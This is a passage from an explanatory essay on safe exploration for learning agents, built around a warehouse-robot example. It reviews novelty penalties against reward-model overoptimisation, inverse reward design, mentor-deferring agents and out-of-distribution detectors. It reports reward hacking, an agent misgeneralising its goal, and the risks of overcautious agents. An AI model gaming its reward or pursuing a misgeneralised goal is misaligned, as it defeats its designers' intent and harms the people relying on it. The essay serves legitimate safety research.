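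5. Return the candidate with the highest value of score − λu, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates per question. "Error only" means choosing the candidate with the smallest u and ignoring the reward model's score.

| Test | Score only | Score minus error | Error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
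| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly other reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent accuracy with fewer candidates, but adding more lowered its accuracy by nearly eight points. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and then fell by only 1.5 points.

As the last column shows, choosing the most typical answer did almost as well as the full method on GSM8K and better on both harder tests, even though the predictor had seen only GSM8K. Most of the benefit therefore came from typicality, and using the reward model's score made the results worse on the harder tests. This is good evidence that an answer's unfamiliarity can be a sign that the evaluator has misjudged it. It is weaker evidence on whether the penalty avoids rejecting correct but unfamiliar answers, since the typical answer was often correct on GSM8K.

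One of Yu and colleagues' examples suggests that the penalty was detecting departures from the required format. The reward model had ranked a long answer about three people's laundry first out of 1,000. The answer halved the wrong person's load and lacked the final line that the instructions required. The penalty moved it to 996th place, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the missing line. On another question, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. In these cases, an odd format coincided with a wrong answer, which may not be true of other tasks.

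### The choice of features

Yu and colleagues also trained a predictor on the outputs of a random network, as random network distillation does. With four fifths of the weight on the predictor's error, accuracy at 512 candidates was 74.9 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent with no penalty and 81.0 per cent when the predictor imitated the reward model's activations. The random version slightly lowered the highest accuracy reached at any number of candidates.

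Both versions measure novelty by prediction error, so the difference must come from the features. A reward model's activations represent the information it uses to score an answer. If they form an unusual pattern, the model probably had little relevant training for that score. Random features also vary with many differences between answers that have no bearing on the score. For the warehouse robot with a learned cost function, this means training the predictor to match the activations of a layer in the cost network. A hand-written cost function has no such layer, so its designers would have to choose the features themselves.

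A predictor can also be too accurate. Larger predictors halved the error on familiar answers, but they gave a final accuracy of 78.4 to 80.2 per cent, compared with at least 81.3 per cent for smaller ones. The larger predictors had apparently also become good at reproducing the activations for unfamiliar answers, which made their error a weaker signal of unfamiliarity.

This predictor, unlike the one behind an exploration bonus, stops learning before anyone uses it, so a robot's own trips could not gradually reduce the penalty.

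### Reading the written reward as evidence

A novelty penalty applies equally to everything unfamiliar. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) derives a more selective caution from how people write reward functions. A designer chooses a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind, so the reward is evidence about what she wants in those situations but not in others.

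In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where it can. Her test environments contain dirt and grass but no lava, which she never thinks of. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests as one that ignores it, so the fact that she left out the penalty is no evidence that she doesn't want it.

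To make this precise, let φ list how many cells of each terrain a route crosses, and let the weights w give the value of one cell of each terrain, so that the reward for the route is w·φ. Alice wrote the weights w̃. In her training environment, these lead to routes with average counts φ̃. The probability that the true weights are w is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's reward, and k measures how good a designer the robot thinks she is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it does not change. The robot does learn something about dirt and grass from her reward.

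Suppose Rob is now sure that a dirt cell is worth −1, but thinks a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −1 (the value Alice's software assigns it), −10 or +5. The short route to the target crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses ten dirt cells.

| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −1, as written | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| +5 | +6 | −10 |
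| Average of the three | −8 | −10 |

Rob drives through the lava if he takes the written reward literally. He also does so if he maximises the average reward, which is −8 for the short route and −10 for the detour. Uncertainty about the reward does not produce caution by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise its worst-case reward over a sample of plausible weights. The worst case is −24 for the short route and −10 for the detour, so Rob takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the general aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little.

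In the harder experiments, the robot had no lava sensor. For each cell, it received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Lava made up 5 per cent of the test maps. When the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 samples of safe terrain, the cautious robot still avoided the lava. It did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which discarded the information the robot needed.

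In the warehouse, this approach interprets a specified cost of zero according to whether the designers considered the situation. Zero is evidence that ordinary driving does no harm in the aisles, where they watched the robot work, but it provides no evidence about the battery store, which they never considered. The robot therefore needs information about which situations the designers considered. If they had watched it cross the store without noticing the cells, the method would treat their zero as a deliberate judgement.

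### A theorem about thorough explorers

Whether an agent can avoid disaster by exploring patiently and learning from its mistakes depends partly on whether it can recover from them. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that it always can. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine what happens without that assumption.

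They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward converges to the best possible from its current situation. This is a modest standard, because an agent at the bottom of a pit can meet it by doing as well as is possible from there.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability one, either happen or eventually become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself.

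The proof rests on the fact that an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop trying things. Suppose it gave up on a course of action after a thousand attempts, although the opportunity kept recurring. Its experience would be consistent with an environment where attempt 1,001 brings maximal reward forever. In that environment, the agent would stay below the optimum if it never made the attempt, so it has to make it. The same reasoning applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. With ε at one in a thousand, the probability of survival is below 1 per cent after 5,000 attempts.

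The theorem covers any event, so it applies to a fire in the battery store as much as to the loss of the robot, even if the reward includes a full penalty for fires. The danger comes from how thoroughly the agent explores, so completing the cost function would not remove it.

The theorem has limited bearing on agents in use today. It describes long-run behaviour but gives no timescale, and an agent whose count bonus has faded does not go on retrying everything. It does cover some agents that explore for information gain, including Inq and, in a slightly weaker version, BayesExp. It need not apply to an agent that simply maximises expected reward given its beliefs, because such an agent may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, a choice Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

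### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Their own proposal, an agent called Mentee, never explores by itself. At each step it either takes the action it currently believes is best or hands control to a mentor, such as a person. It is more likely to hand over control the more it expects to learn about the environment or the mentor's habits by watching. Mentee therefore uses expected information gain, which other designs reward with a bonus, to determine when to defer to the mentor.

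Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a one in five chance of containing a trap that took away 30 units of reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of its steps.

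Mentee is safe only when exploring. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still enter a trap because it has generalised badly. But a mentor may protect it from dangers that the mentor doesn't know about. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may never carry out some dangerous sequences of actions because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A warehouse driver who always uses the aisles would keep the robot out of the battery store while controlling it, even without knowing about the cells.

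### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Later researchers have looked for guarantees that also cover the steps an agent takes alone. Such guarantees require some assumption, because an untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting disaster, and the agent can't tell which from its experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't constantly ask a mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor follows a policy of a kind that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, both the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's own and the share of steps on which it asks for help can approach zero over a long enough run.

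They also point out that constrained agents without a mentor get comparable guarantees only if they begin with a policy known to be safe, someone resets them periodically, and they observe their safety costs. The battery store does not meet the last condition.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that aims for high reward as well as safety. The agent takes an action only if a mentor has recommended it in a state within a certain distance of the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help. The proof assumes *local generalisation*, which means that applying the mentor's advice from a state at distance D changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, for some fixed L. Under this and a few standard assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions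 become rarer.

Unlike with a novelty bonus, a state counts as familiar here only if the mentor gave advice in it, so unsupervised trips through the battery store would never make the store familiar.

### Three designs for the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot could combine caution with exploration in several ways. Suppose β is 2, the shares, novelty and cost gaps are as before, and each visit to the battery store does 10 units of uncounted damage.

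Its designers could multiply the bonus n by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how thoroughly people have checked the cost in each place. If they have checked the empty rooms and the aisles but not the store, the bonus in the store would be at or near zero. Singha proposes a related method that discounts the reward itself wherever value estimates or annotators disagree. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small test worlds, but the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that any safety constraints are specified correctly.

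Alternatively, the robot could stop at each unfamiliar door, ask a person whether to go in, and remember the answer.

The strictest design permits only options that people know to be acceptable, which here means the aisles. This reverses the default of an ordinary shield, which permits whatever its specification doesn't mark as unsafe. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent of this type, designed by Kosoy, that takes an action in a given state only if it has seen a mentor do the same. Such an agent is practical only where the same states recur.

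| Design | Share of outings to empty rooms | Expected cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus everywhere | 32% | 0.80 |
| Bonus only where people have checked the cost | 35% | 0.12 |
| Asking someone who knows about the cells | 35% | 0 |
| Asking someone who doesn't, and says yes | 32% | 0.80 |
| Approved aisles only | 0% | 0 |

The restricted bonus does better than no bonus because it diverts some of the robot's time to rooms known to be safe. But it removes only one reason to enter the store. The robot still goes there on about 1 per cent of its outings, and if it discovers that the store is a shortcut, the reward for deliveries will lead it to return.

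Asking a person addresses both reasons, since a refusal also applies to deliveries. The result depends on what the person knows. An uninformed "yes" may do lasting harm, because the robot will treat the store as approved from then on.

An approved list gives the strongest protection against irreversible harm such as a fire, but only if somebody has checked its options for harm. If the designers just list the robot's usual routes, they may approve the strip beside the loading machine. The list also prevents the robot from finding out that an empty room would make a useful depot. A sensible compromise is to start with a short list and let the robot ask for additions, using novelty to decide which ones are worth asking about.

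### Too much caution

A cautious agent also misses good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. If the unknown terrain in Rob's example were worth +5 per cell, the detour would leave him 16 points worse off. The problem is worse for a robot on its first day, because everything is unfamiliar and an approved list based on its own record would be empty.

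The worst-case rule can even stop a robot from moving. Which outcome counts as worst depends on the reference point the robot compares outcomes with. If the reference is staying at the start, a robot that is very unsure about everything else will try to stay there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing with the terrain the robot would normally have crossed in training, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

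Weakening the penalty would let the robot explore more, but it could then enter lava as well as find gold. More information would help it tell them apart, and it can sometimes get that information without visiting a place. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use novelty to help choose which imaginary situations to show a person. Their system first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then generates sequences of behaviour that are very novel, have a very high or low predicted reward, or make its reward estimates disagree. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system updates its estimates. This cycle repeats before any agent is deployed.

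In a simple navigation task, Reddy and colleagues' system learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods learned to recognise none, and the agents they produced failed 75 per cent of the time. The users in these tests were simulated. The model of the environment was also learned from random movements in a training environment. Such movements could do damage in a real building, although Reddy and colleagues suggest that safe demonstrations could replace them. For the warehouse robot, an imaginary trip through the battery store would not crack the floor, but it helps only if the person who sees it realises that the floor is weak.

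### The burden on people

Suppose again that a building has a thousand unlisted rooms, 200 of which contain a hazard like the battery store. At two minutes per question, asking about every room takes about 33 hours. If the supervisor recognises nine hazards out of ten, visiting each approved room once does 200 units of damage, instead of the 2,000 from visiting every room once. The questions seem worth the time in a building that seldom changes, but less so if every new arrangement of the stock counts as a new state.

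Under the guarantee from Plaut and colleagues, questions become increasingly rare, but there can still be a great many of them. The upper bound on questions over T steps is proportional to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require up to 100,000 questions with two dimensions, and up to about 770,000 with the 26 dimensions of a simulated walking robot. These are worst-case limits, and real environments may need far fewer.

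A supervisor may also look after several robots. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person's attention. An agent can search for the answer, ask for it, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. They prove that no rule that considers each task separately is always optimal. For example, an agent with other work to do may do well to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. Their method, which considers how pairs of tasks delay each other, reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules. Robots that each ask whenever their own novelty passes a threshold would therefore probably waste some of their supervisor's time. However, the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is the difficult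 part in the battery store.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a policy that adapts a robot's requests for help to its progress and to the results of past interventions. This suits a robot that gets stuck, but it would work poorly in the battery store, where the robot makes excellent progress and so would seem not to need help.

### Hazards that the detector can't see

All of these designs need to detect what is unfamiliar, and the features they use to do so may not capture the hazard. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal features to flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its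 features hardly distinguished them, and no distance measure can recover information that the features lack.

Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, a detector may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the best choice for one kind of image made detection worse for others. Designers could not choose combinations this way for a hazard they had forgotten, because they could not supply examples of it.

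In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in an agent that could ask for help. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent tended to run past the coin to the right-hand wall. Letting it ask a second, better-trained agent for help improved its results. But when it asked because it was unsure what to do, it mostly asked at the wall, after it had missed the coin. Using an anomaly detector on the agent's internal features to decide when to ask worked better, but only about as well as asking at random.

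To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two models directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The model that received the screen as input requested help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The model that received only the agent's internal features requested help 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, apparently because those features did not represent the coin. The agent had not needed to represent it during training, when running to the right was enough.

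This limits the advice to imitate the evaluator's own features. Those features can reveal an unusual combination of things that the evaluator represents, but not something it leaves out. Training a cost network on the aisles and the marked zones doesn't require it to represent how a floor is built, so it may treat the battery store as more grey floor, with a low cost and low novelty. Raw camera images retain more detail, but they can't show the cells under the panels. A detector can also easily miss a small part of an image, and in CoinRun the detector that used raw images did worse than the one that used internal features.

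For hazards like these, people need a reason to inspect the floor that doesn't depend on what the robot observes. Asking at random did surprisingly well in CoinRun, and the warehouse could similarly have staff inspect the robot's route after a random 5 per cent of its outings. On average, they would find the cracked cells after 20 visits to the store and about 200 units of damage. This is slow, but it would work even if neither the cost function nor the novelty detector contained any information about the floor.
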